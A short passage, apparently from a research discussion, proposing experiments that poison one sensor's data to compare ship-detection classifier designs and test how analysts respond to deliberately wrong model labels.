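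Researchers could test the final decision with public radar and optical images of the same ships. They could poison the data for one sensor, then compare two separate classifiers with a single model that receives both kinds of image. Counting missed ships and false detections separately would show which design protects against which error.

Human review needs its own experiment, because the studies in the table evaluate only the model's output. Analysts could judge a stream of harmless events while a model supplies labels, some of them deliberately wrong. Half would see each label before making their own judgement, and half only afterwards. If the stream included events the model had rejected, the experiment could measure how often analysts find missed events as well as how often they dismiss false alarms.
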